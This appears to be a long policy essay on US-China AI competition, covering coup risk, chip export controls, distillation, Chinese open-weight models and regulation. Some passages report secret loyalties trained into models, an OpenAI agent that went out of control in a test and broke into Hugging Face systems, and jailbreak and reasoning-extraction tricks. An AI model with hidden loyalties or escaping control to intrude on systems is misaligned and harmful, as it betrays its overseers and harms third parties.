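Someone might also use AI to seize power and end a country's democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could do this, and little of its analysis depends on the type of regime. Any ruler now needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and if AI can replace them, that check on power disappears in the United States as well as in China.

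"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three factors that raise the risk of a small group using AI to seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally, rather than to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model during training, so that it behaved normally until it had a chance to help with a coup. A few people could get exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at weapons design, hacking, persuasion or strategy. The plotters might be a president, a group of generals or the executives of an AI company.

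Secret loyalties are a more serious version of the Pentagon's worry about Anthropic. A government that relies on a model it can't fully inspect has good reason to fear the people who trained it, and Davidson and his co-authors recommend independent audits. They also want AI systems, especially military ones, to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. An "all lawful uses" contract would in principle allow such a refusal, because a coup is illegal. But a president attempting one would claim that the orders were lawful, so somebody has to build in the refusal beforehand. A supplier that did this without the Pentagon's consent might count as a supply-chain risk under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law.

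The exclusive-access problem complicates the authoritarian-misuse argument. A large American lead, concentrated in one or two closely guarded projects, would protect Americans from foreign governments but make them more vulnerable to whoever ran those projects. Spreading access among Congress, the courts, rival companies and allied governments would reduce that danger but give Chinese spies more targets.

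### How much worse would a Chinese lead be?

Some writers on AI risk have asked whether a Chinese lead in AI would be much worse than an American one. They argue, among other things, that supporters of an American lead imagine "democracy" in control of powerful AI, when the people in control would be whoever held office and a few executives. Ambitious politicians in any country might use such power to stay in office. This is a good reply to anyone who treats American control as safe, but it doesn't show that the risks are equal. An American president who wanted to rule permanently would have to defeat courts, state governments, the opposition and probably several AI companies. The CCP already holds power and faces none of these obstacles.

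Another argument is about foreign policy. China has not fought a major war since 1979, while the United States has fought several and often punishes individuals abroad. In 2025, for example, it imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court and on Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert who had criticised Israel. AI could make it practical to impose such sanctions on thousands of critics. People in countries that the United States has attacked or threatened may not see an American lead in AI as the safer outcome.

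China's treatment of Hong Kong is better evidence of what it does to a free society once it has the power than its record abroad, because until recently it was too weak to impose its will on distant countries. After Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, the city's largest pro-democracy newspaper closed and a court jailed 45 opposition politicians and activists, most of whom had done little more than organise or run in an unofficial primary election. Hong Kong was already Chinese territory, so China would not necessarily govern Japan or Germany this way. But people in Taiwan, which Beijing also claims, have good reason to think a Chinese lead in AI would be very different from an American one.

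A few writers suggest that the CCP might handle very advanced AI more safely, because a party obsessed with control would not tolerate a system it couldn't control. That is possible, but officials in China also have strong reasons to hide bad news. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. An engineer who noticed that a prestigious AI system was misbehaving might keep quiet for fear of similar treatment. American companies have their own reasons to play down problems, but their employees can at least go to the press. If nobody could control the system, it would make little difference which government had built it.

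For Americans, Taiwanese and citizens of other democracies that China might coerce, the evidence favours an American lead in AI, probably by a wide margin. Who leads matters less for most people in China, since their government could repress them without being ahead. For much of the rest of the world, which lead would be better depends on how each power would treat weaker countries, and American elections and courts offer those countries little protection.

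## Restricting what authoritarian states can obtain: chips, models and know-how

The obvious way to prevent authoritarian governments from misusing advanced AI is to stop them from getting it. The United States has tried this since October 2022, mainly by restricting the sale of chips to China. The restrictions have left Chinese AI companies short of compute, but they have not yet given American companies a long lead. They also slow China's AI industry as a whole much more than they hinder repression.

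### Why chips

Chips are easier to control than ideas or people because so few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. To print the finest circuits, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to feed them data quickly enough, and three companies in South Korea and the United States supply nearly all of it. The US government also claims authority over many foreign-made chips, on the grounds that their makers use American technology.

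Controls on the chips China can buy are weak without controls on the equipment it needs to make its own, and the reverse is also true. If the US government blocked only chips, Chinese chipmakers would gain a captive market and could buy the machines to supply it. Anthropic says that China has no EUV lithography machines and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale, but that Chinese factories still benefit from gaps in the controls on older machines and their maintenance.

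### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The first rules required licences for chips above a set performance and for advanced chipmaking equipment. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that stayed under the limit, so in October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the limit. The Bureau also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, which bars them from receiving American technology without a licence, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. From that November, companies headquartered in China needed a licence for advanced chips even for their offices and data centres abroad, according to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig.

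In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights (a model's trained parameters). Companies and allied governments objected, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In July it relented, and in August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power.

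The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into effect in January. The Bureau had previously refused licences for such chips by default, but now it would judge each application individually. Sellers had to show that American customers would not face delays, send samples to an independent American laboratory, and keep shipments to China below half of what they sold in the United States. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

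A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that very few H200 chips had been exported to China so far (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the obstacle was the Chinese government, which was limiting imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. It let the first batches through to ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several big Chinese internet companies eventually got about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

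The US government has also treated export controls as negotiable. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). Stan (2026) reports that in June 2026 it held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, although an interagency panel had approved the listings.

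Policy tightened again in November 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November amid a scandal over his relationship with an executive linked to Megaspeed, a cloud company that federal investigators were examining over possible chip exports to China (BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026) gives a timeline). Four days later the government released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It makes four main changes:

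- Sellers need a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the Bureau considers smuggling from these countries likely. American companies operating there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.
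- Factories must meet stricter tests before they can treat a chip designed by certain foreign companies as exempt from the controls.
- The AI Diffusion Rule formally disappears, along with its control on model weights.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the limit for "a large amount" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that accounts for the size of the numbers a chip works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than a company needs to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau will decide case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

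Neither the Bureau's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes mentions withdrawing the H200 policy. But on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, and had no plans to resume.

### Smuggling, renting and copying

Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a third country and send them on to China. In the largest case Anthropic cites, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

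Renting chips was simpler and mostly legal. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. The November rule should make this much harder. It counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. But enforcement depends on what the seller knows about the final customer, and a customer can hide its Chinese owners behind shell companies.

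Officials often can't prove which chips a Chinese lab used. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July a White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

Distillation also gets round chip controls, because it lets a lab benefit from computing that an American company has already paid for. The lab opens accounts, often thousands of fake ones, to collect huge numbers of answers for its own model to learn from. The American model's reasoning is particularly valuable because it shows how to reach an answer. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, a trick that helped them extract this reasoning (Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

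A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. Extracting abilities this way is an ordinary technique that American developers use on their own models, so a law against it would have to distinguish permitted copying from theft.

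### Deny China chips, or sell them?

Anthropic wants more money for enforcement, tighter controls on equipment and penalties for distillation. Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, want China to run on American technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Both sides want the United States to win, but their positions rest on different assumptions.

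| | For tighter controls to work | For sales to work |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Chinese labs can't replace the American chips they lose | Chinese labs will buy American chips if allowed, and Huawei will lose customers |
| Chinese chip production | It stays far behind for years | It will catch up, and sooner if controls guarantee it a market |
| Timelines | The most important advances come within a few years | The contest lasts long enough for customers and standards to decide it |

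The H200 episode is the best test of substitution so far, and it counts against Nvidia's theory. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government kept most of them out. The United States can't keep China dependent on American chips if Beijing refuses to let them in. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese-made chips were already taking over the country's market.

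Critics reply that Beijing learned this lesson from the controls. China's chip programmes began well before 2022, but Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy from Huawei while they could get better chips from Nvidia. The controls gave Huawei willing customers, and their orders pay for its research. The critics are probably right about this, but selling chips now wouldn't necessarily undo the effect, because Beijing has seen that Washington can cut off the supply at any time.

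Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market is also weak evidence that it can make enough chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output is a small and shrinking fraction of Nvidia's. The most important unknown is China's progress on EUV lithography. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet made working chips with it. The government was aiming to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Producing chips in large numbers would take years more.

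The case for controls therefore depends heavily on when AI transforms economies and armies. Suppose controls keep China a year further behind in AI until 2032, but also bring forward a competitive Chinese chip industry from 2040 to 2035. If the transformation happens by 2030, the controls help when it counts, and the stronger Chinese chip industry arrives too late to matter much. If it takes until 2040, as Jeffrey Ding's history of electricity would suggest, the United States gains a brief early advantage but faces a stronger competitor in the years that decide the outcome. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so its support for controls is consistent with its forecast. The rapid progress of 2026 makes that forecast more believable, though this progress has been in what AI can do rather than in how quickly armies and factories adopt it.

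### What Chinese executives say

Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese labs blame export controls for their lack of compute. One executive at a large, unnamed cloud company called the impact of American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's own chip industry. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

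Executives have reasons to complain of a chip shortage, since it excuses a weaker model and helps them ask their own government for subsidies or import permits. Anthropic also chose which quotations to use. But a company that admits to a shortage risks worrying its investors and customers, and the companies' actions are consistent with their statements. They rented chips abroad and bought H200s even as Beijing pressed them to use Chinese chips. After the November rule and the American clampdown on distillation, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the outlook for Chinese developers as dire.

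All this is good evidence that the controls hurt. It doesn't tell us how many months of lead they are worth.

### Could controls secure a lead of 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic says, without giving a calculation, that if the United States and its allies block smuggling, offshore access and distillation, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". If Chinese models were six months behind in mid-2026, a 12-month lead by mid-2028 would mean that Chinese labs had made 18 months of progress in 24 months, or three-quarters of the American pace. A 24-month lead would mean that they had made only six months of progress, or a quarter of the American pace.

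The claim is easier to believe if compute largely determines progress. Up to 2024, the compute used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the 11-fold American advantage that Anthropic expects under tighter controls would amount to a lead of 18 to 21 months. But the same method overestimates the current lead. American companies already have about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should put them 14 to 17 months ahead. Most estimates of their actual lead are between two and nine months.

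Copying probably explains much of the difference, so Anthropic is right that the forecast depends on stopping it. But controls can stop only some of it, since ideas also spread through published papers and experienced staff. A lead of about a year looks achievable if enforcement is good. A two-year lead would require Chinese progress to slow more than it has at any time since the controls began.

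### Do controls get in the way of safety talks?

Anthropic argues that a large lead makes cooperation on safety easier. Labs in a close race have less time to test their models, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Critics reply that China will not cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to hold it back.

Strict controls did not stop the American and Chinese governments from discussing AI guardrails in Beijing in May and announcing a dialogue before their November summit. But American officials delayed the listing of DeepSeek, evidently because they thought more restrictions would harm diplomacy. In October China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). Restrictions may also do less visible damage if they cause Chinese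 scientists who argue for caution to lose influence at home, though nobody has measured this effect.

### Chinese open-weight models in the West

Some officials want to restrict Americans' access to Chinese AI, in addition to China's access to American chips and its distillation of American models. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that many American companies prefer Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and good, to more powerful but expensive American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee compares these models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove.

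The comparison is imperfect because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sends no data to the developer, unlike someone who uses a Chinese chatbot over the internet. Three other dangers remain.

Censorship is the concern about Chinese models most closely connected with authoritarianism. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often avoid or distort subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. Users can retrain an open-weight model to answer properly, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but most will not do so.

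Safeguards against misuse are weaker too. Anthropic cites tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, in which a version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards. The American models complied with 8%.

Hidden flaws are the hardest danger to assess. The House committee warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. In 2025, for example, the security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a request mentioned a subject the CCP considers sensitive. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training rather than deliberate sabotage.

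Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived U.S. attempts to restrict Chinese AI models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, says officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. 华侨网's *下黑手！Kimi K3发布后，美国政府被曝考虑对中国AI模型实施限制措施* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same report, says the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in 2025, but other officials stopped the rules because they feared regulation would stifle innovation. The White House had also considered making American companies liable for data leaks if they used Chinese models.

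On 24 July, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, published a statement against premature restrictions on open-weight models. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall a model after its release. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates points of failure. Some signatories sell chips or cloud services to people who run open models, and Xinhua, as China's state news agency, had a clear interest in publicising their case.

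That same month, an unreleased OpenAI agent went out of control during a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to defend itself. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) cites this case and adds that an American ban would not protect anyone from foreign hackers, who could still download the models. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) points out that a ban would also be nearly impossible to enforce against people who already have copies.

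By mid-October the government had not put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List. Zhou describes a narrower approach of technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for American competitors. The House committee's November recommendations likewise start with building an American alternative and finding out where Chinese models are in use. This order is sensible because companies will keep choosing Chinese models as long as no American model is as good at the price. Limits on Chinese models in government systems and critical infrastructure are also easier to justify than a general ban, since a hidden flaw would do the most harm there and officials can check what is running.

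### Repression or economic growth?

Most of these measures would do little to help people in Xinjiang, though proponents often cite the region to justify them. Reading a whole country's messages takes little compute. If each of China's roughly 1.1 billion internet users wrote about 2,000 words a day, fewer than 1,000 H200 chips running at 30% of their rated speed could check all of it with a 7-billion-parameter language model. A model ten times larger would need fewer than 10,000 chips, about as many as several Chinese internet companies have each bought legally.

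More ambitious tools would need far more computing power. Giving every citizen a personal propaganda agent, as Amodei imagines, would require holding long conversations with hundreds of millions of people at once, and a chip shortage could delay that for years.

| Measure | Effect on repression in China | Effect on China's economy |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips | Small for today's surveillance, larger for tools that need constant computing | Slows AI in every industry |
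| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Similar, but over a longer period | Also affects phones, cars and other products with advanced chips |
| Limits on remote access | Small, since police can use computers at home | Hits companies that train models abroad |
| Measures against distillation | Small, since older models are good enough for censorship | Slows the spread of new abilities |
| Limits on Chinese models in the West | None | Costs Chinese developers customers |
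| Entity listing of surveillance companies | Direct, if they depend on American parts | Small |

Only the last of these measures specifically targets repression. In October 2019 the Commerce Department listed eight Chinese companies, including the facial-recognition firm Megvii, and 20 government bodies for their role in repression in Xinjiang. The companies stayed in business, partly because they could buy many components elsewhere, so even a measure aimed at repression had limited effect.

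The November 2026 rule has a different purpose. The Bureau lists weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation as examples of what a rival could do with American compute, but not the surveillance of a country's own people. It also exempts the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media, because it says they do not pose a comparable threat to national security. In China such systems can promote official news and bury criticism.

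American policy does not consistently target authoritarian governments either. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy, each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Chip controls make more sense as a way to limit a rival's military power than as a way to protect people from their own government. The controls also harm Chinese hospitals and manufacturers, and proponents who say they have no quarrel with the Chinese people should take that harm into account.

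## Accelerating at home: the case against regulation and the case for speed

Export controls are meant to slow China down. The United States can also try to stay ahead by going faster itself. People argue from this that Western governments should avoid rules that would slow their own AI companies, and also that governments should speed AI up with public money, power plants and military contracts. A government can do either without the other. Anthropic, for example, has asked for faster permits for data centres and power lines, and has also endorsed a California law that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans.

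A rule endangers the American lead, which most estimates put at two to nine months, only if it uses up a meaningful part of it. A rule that holds back every finished model for three weeks of testing shortens the lead by about three weeks in total, because the company keeps developing the next model in the meantime. A rule that takes up 5% of a lab's research effort does more damage over time, since the lab then makes only 11.4 months of progress in a year. If China's pace stayed the same, that rule would take ten years to use up a six-month lead. The politicians and companies that have cited China against particular rules have rarely, if ever, published such an estimate.

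### Facial recognition in 2018

Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate in April 2018 after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help and which would not. According to the transcript in CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), Zuckerberg said companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that American companies still had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, later cited the remark as a warning against consent requirements. That reading is a little unfair, because he had just endorsed consent, though he didn't explain which rules would go too far.

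His worry had some basis. VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems* noted that the Chinese company SenseTime had just raised $600 million. Its rival Megvii had raised $460 million and had beaten Google, Facebook and Microsoft in a contest at a computer vision conference. But VentureBeat attributed the Chinese companies' strength to their partnership with the government, which had a facial database of its citizens. Beraja and colleagues' finding that police contracts led Chinese companies to release more software also suggests that working with the government helped them. A consent rule for tagging friends in photos would not have changed these advantages.

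Congress never passed such a rule, but in November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut the system down anyway and delete the faceprints of more than a billion people (O'Brien and Ortutay 2021, *Facebook is ending its controversial face recognition system*). The company cited growing societal concerns and regulators' failure to provide clear rules, according to the law firm Hunton's *Facebook to End Use of Its Facial Recognition System*. Regulation probably contributed too, since Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law that requires consent for biometric data. So privacy rules can make a company abandon a product, but photo tagging has very little to do with the balance of power between states.

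### California's SB 1047

The 2024 campaign against SB 1047 concerned a rule aimed much more directly at frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe such as an attack on the power grid, and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to such a catastrophe.

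The website that warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" received funding from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Transformer. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in a letter to Wiener that the bill would weaken the country's global lead in technology. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported federal regulation that "ensures that the U.S. maintains its lead in AI development". PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported that OpenAI also predicted the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

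Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The bill covered any developer doing business in California, so a company would have gained little by moving its engineers to Texas. The bill would have added limited work, because 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish safety frameworks and test their models for severe risks. Anthropic, which warns about China more than most companies do, told California's governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

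The opponents' better argument was that a company that could be liable for what strangers did with its open-weight models might stop publishing them, and users would then turn to Chinese ones. Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, was among those worried about the bill's effect on open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but by July 2026 the two best open-weight models in the British AI Security Institute's tests were Chinese. The veto therefore didn't preserve an American lead in open models, although the bill might have put American models further behind.

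### The AI Action Plan and the fight over state laws

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 cites the race with China as a reason to regulate AI less and to build and adopt it faster. To reduce regulation, it directs federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when they award AI-related funds. To increase speed, it proposes lighter environmental reviews for data centres, federal land to build them on, a bigger electricity grid and faster adoption of AI by the Pentagon. Its most concrete comparison with China is that American electricity capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. It offers no comparable evidence on how much any regulation reduces the American lead. Alongside deregulation, the plan calls for research on controlling AI systems, tests of frontier models for national security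 risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Companies had asked for much of this. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the plan, according to Transformer, and cited competition with the country as a reason to build data centres, buy AI for government and loosen copyright limits on training data.

Overriding, or "preempting", state AI laws has proved much harder. In 2025 Republicans tried to include a ten-year moratorium on such laws in their main budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump argued that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race" (quoted in ASIS International, *Trump Signs AI EO*).

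When Congress again failed to act, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and argues that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The order doesn't name China or estimate what state laws cost. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on matters such as child safety and states' own use of AI.

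The order's main example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Compliance might have slowed the spread of AI through Colorado's businesses, but it would hardly have slowed a lab training a frontier model. State laws should therefore worry people who think the contest depends on adoption, as David Sacks and Jeffrey Ding do in different ways, more than people who think it depends on having the best model. State rules do form a patchwork, with 38 states adopting about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to ASIS. American companies still had the best models at the end of that year.

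As of late November 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The White House published a framework for such a law in March. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no such power. By then Colorado had replaced its law with a weaker one, before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

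The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and a June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still regulate businesses that use AI. In November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. Democrats take over the House in January, so a broad override looks less likely than it did a year ago.

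Republican leaders still cite China. When Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium in September, he also said that AI companies "can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His warning about China is a reasonable argument against a moratorium that only Americans observe, but not against an audit. Trump went further and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. This assumes that the president will always use AI well, so the argument depends entirely on premise 4.

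### Europe and Britain

European officials also want lighter rules, but their argument is economic and would apply even if China were a democracy. They mostly worry about falling behind both the United States and China. In his 2024 report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, mainly to reduce costs and give regulators time to finish technical standards.

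Britain comes closer to the American argument. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in February 2025 that Western, liberal, democratic countries should lead in AI. But his government's reported reason for delaying a promised bill on the most powerful models was to stay in step with the Trump administration.

Two staff members of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, made the argument about Europe more bluntly in a 2025 Washington Examiner op-ed, *‘Green computing’ and woke AI is a gift to China*. They wrote that European climate goals risked starving Western AI companies of energy, and cited an estimate that training GPT-4 had used 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That figure shows that AI needs a lot of power, but not that European climate policy had held back any Western model. Most leading Western models are trained in American data centres.

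### Does China regulate its own companies?

People who warn that rules will let China win often speak as if China had none. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said that there were calls in America to break up technology companies but that nobody in China would do so. AI Now points out that China soon took tougher antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent and added data protection laws.

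AI companies in China also face checks before release. Since August 2023, developers have had to complete a security assessment and register any chatbot that could influence public opinion before offering it to the public. The national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 services.

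These rules exist largely to protect the CCP from criticism, and they exempt AI that a company uses only for research or internally, so Chinese labs can train what they like and do the paperwork later. Still, the rules do burden Chinese developers, which is enough to rebut the claim that only the West handicaps itself. Opponents of regulation could fairly cite China's crackdown on its technology companies from 2020 to 2022, which wiped more than a trillion dollars off their market value, as a warning about the cost of regulation.

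There is also evidence that regulation has delayed AI products in Europe. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 after a request from the Irish data protection regulator, and launched a limited version nine months later. That delay is as long as the highest common estimate of the American lead, but it affected Europeans' use of a finished product, while Meta went on training new models in the United States.

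Some supporters of regulation argue that it would speed adoption, because people use technology they trust. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI products did more good than harm. China has stricter rules on chatbots, but it has also had decades of fast growth and a censored press, either of which might explain the difference. Meta's experience is more direct evidence that distrust holds products back. Ars Technica's *Meta pulls facial recognition code from its smart glasses* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company removed unreleased face-recognition code from its smart-glasses app one day after Wired revealed it. Better rules might have reassured the public, but nobody has measured how much they would speed adoption, so this argument is no better supported than the claim it answers.

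### The case for speed

The case for acceleration is stronger than the case against most rules, because some things only governments can do. Private companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so a subsidy would add little. But companies can't approve a power line. If China keeps adding energy capacity much faster than the United States, cheap electricity could eventually make up for its weaker chips. And if AI increasingly improves itself, chips that start running this year will be worth more than chips delayed three years by the lack of a grid connection.

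Speed can also serve safety. A country that is 12 months ahead can spend six months fixing a dangerous model and still be in front, which a country with a two-month lead can't do. Defenders who get a hacking tool first can use it to find flaws in their own systems. Fast progress also brings medical treatments and economic growth sooner, so delay harms people even when nobody can identify them.

Ding's history of slow adoption is a reason to start military purchasing early, even though it sounds like an argument for patience. If an army needs a decade to reorganise around AI, it can't wait until a crisis to start. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Scale AI was among the companies that pushed for this kind of growth, and its chief executive told Congress that the country quickest to integrate new technology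 into warfare wins. Palantir's technology chief told Wall Street analysts in 2025 that "we are at war with China", as Povolny (2025) recounts in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*. Both companies sell to the Pentagon, but the point about slow armies could still be right.

The biggest weakness of the case for speed is that Chinese labs can copy American advances, so faster American progress speeds them up too unless American companies protect their methods and models.

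The danger also depends on what a government speeds up. Speeding up power line construction or military logistics adds less to the risk of losing control of AI than racing to automate AI research, although the extra electricity will end up powering research too. Funding software repairs would be safer still. AI already finds flaws faster than people can fix them, so paying more people to fix them would speed up defence without making any model more capable.

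### Would a race to superintelligence defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if the assumptions behind an all-out race to superintelligence are true, racing would be self-defeating. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Those who want the United States to race for it assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. To be decisive, the advantage would have to arrive too suddenly for rivals to keep up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

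Katzke and Futerman think a state would have to get past three dangers to win such a race:

- **War.** If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has reason to attack American data centres before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the United States gains little by racing. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.
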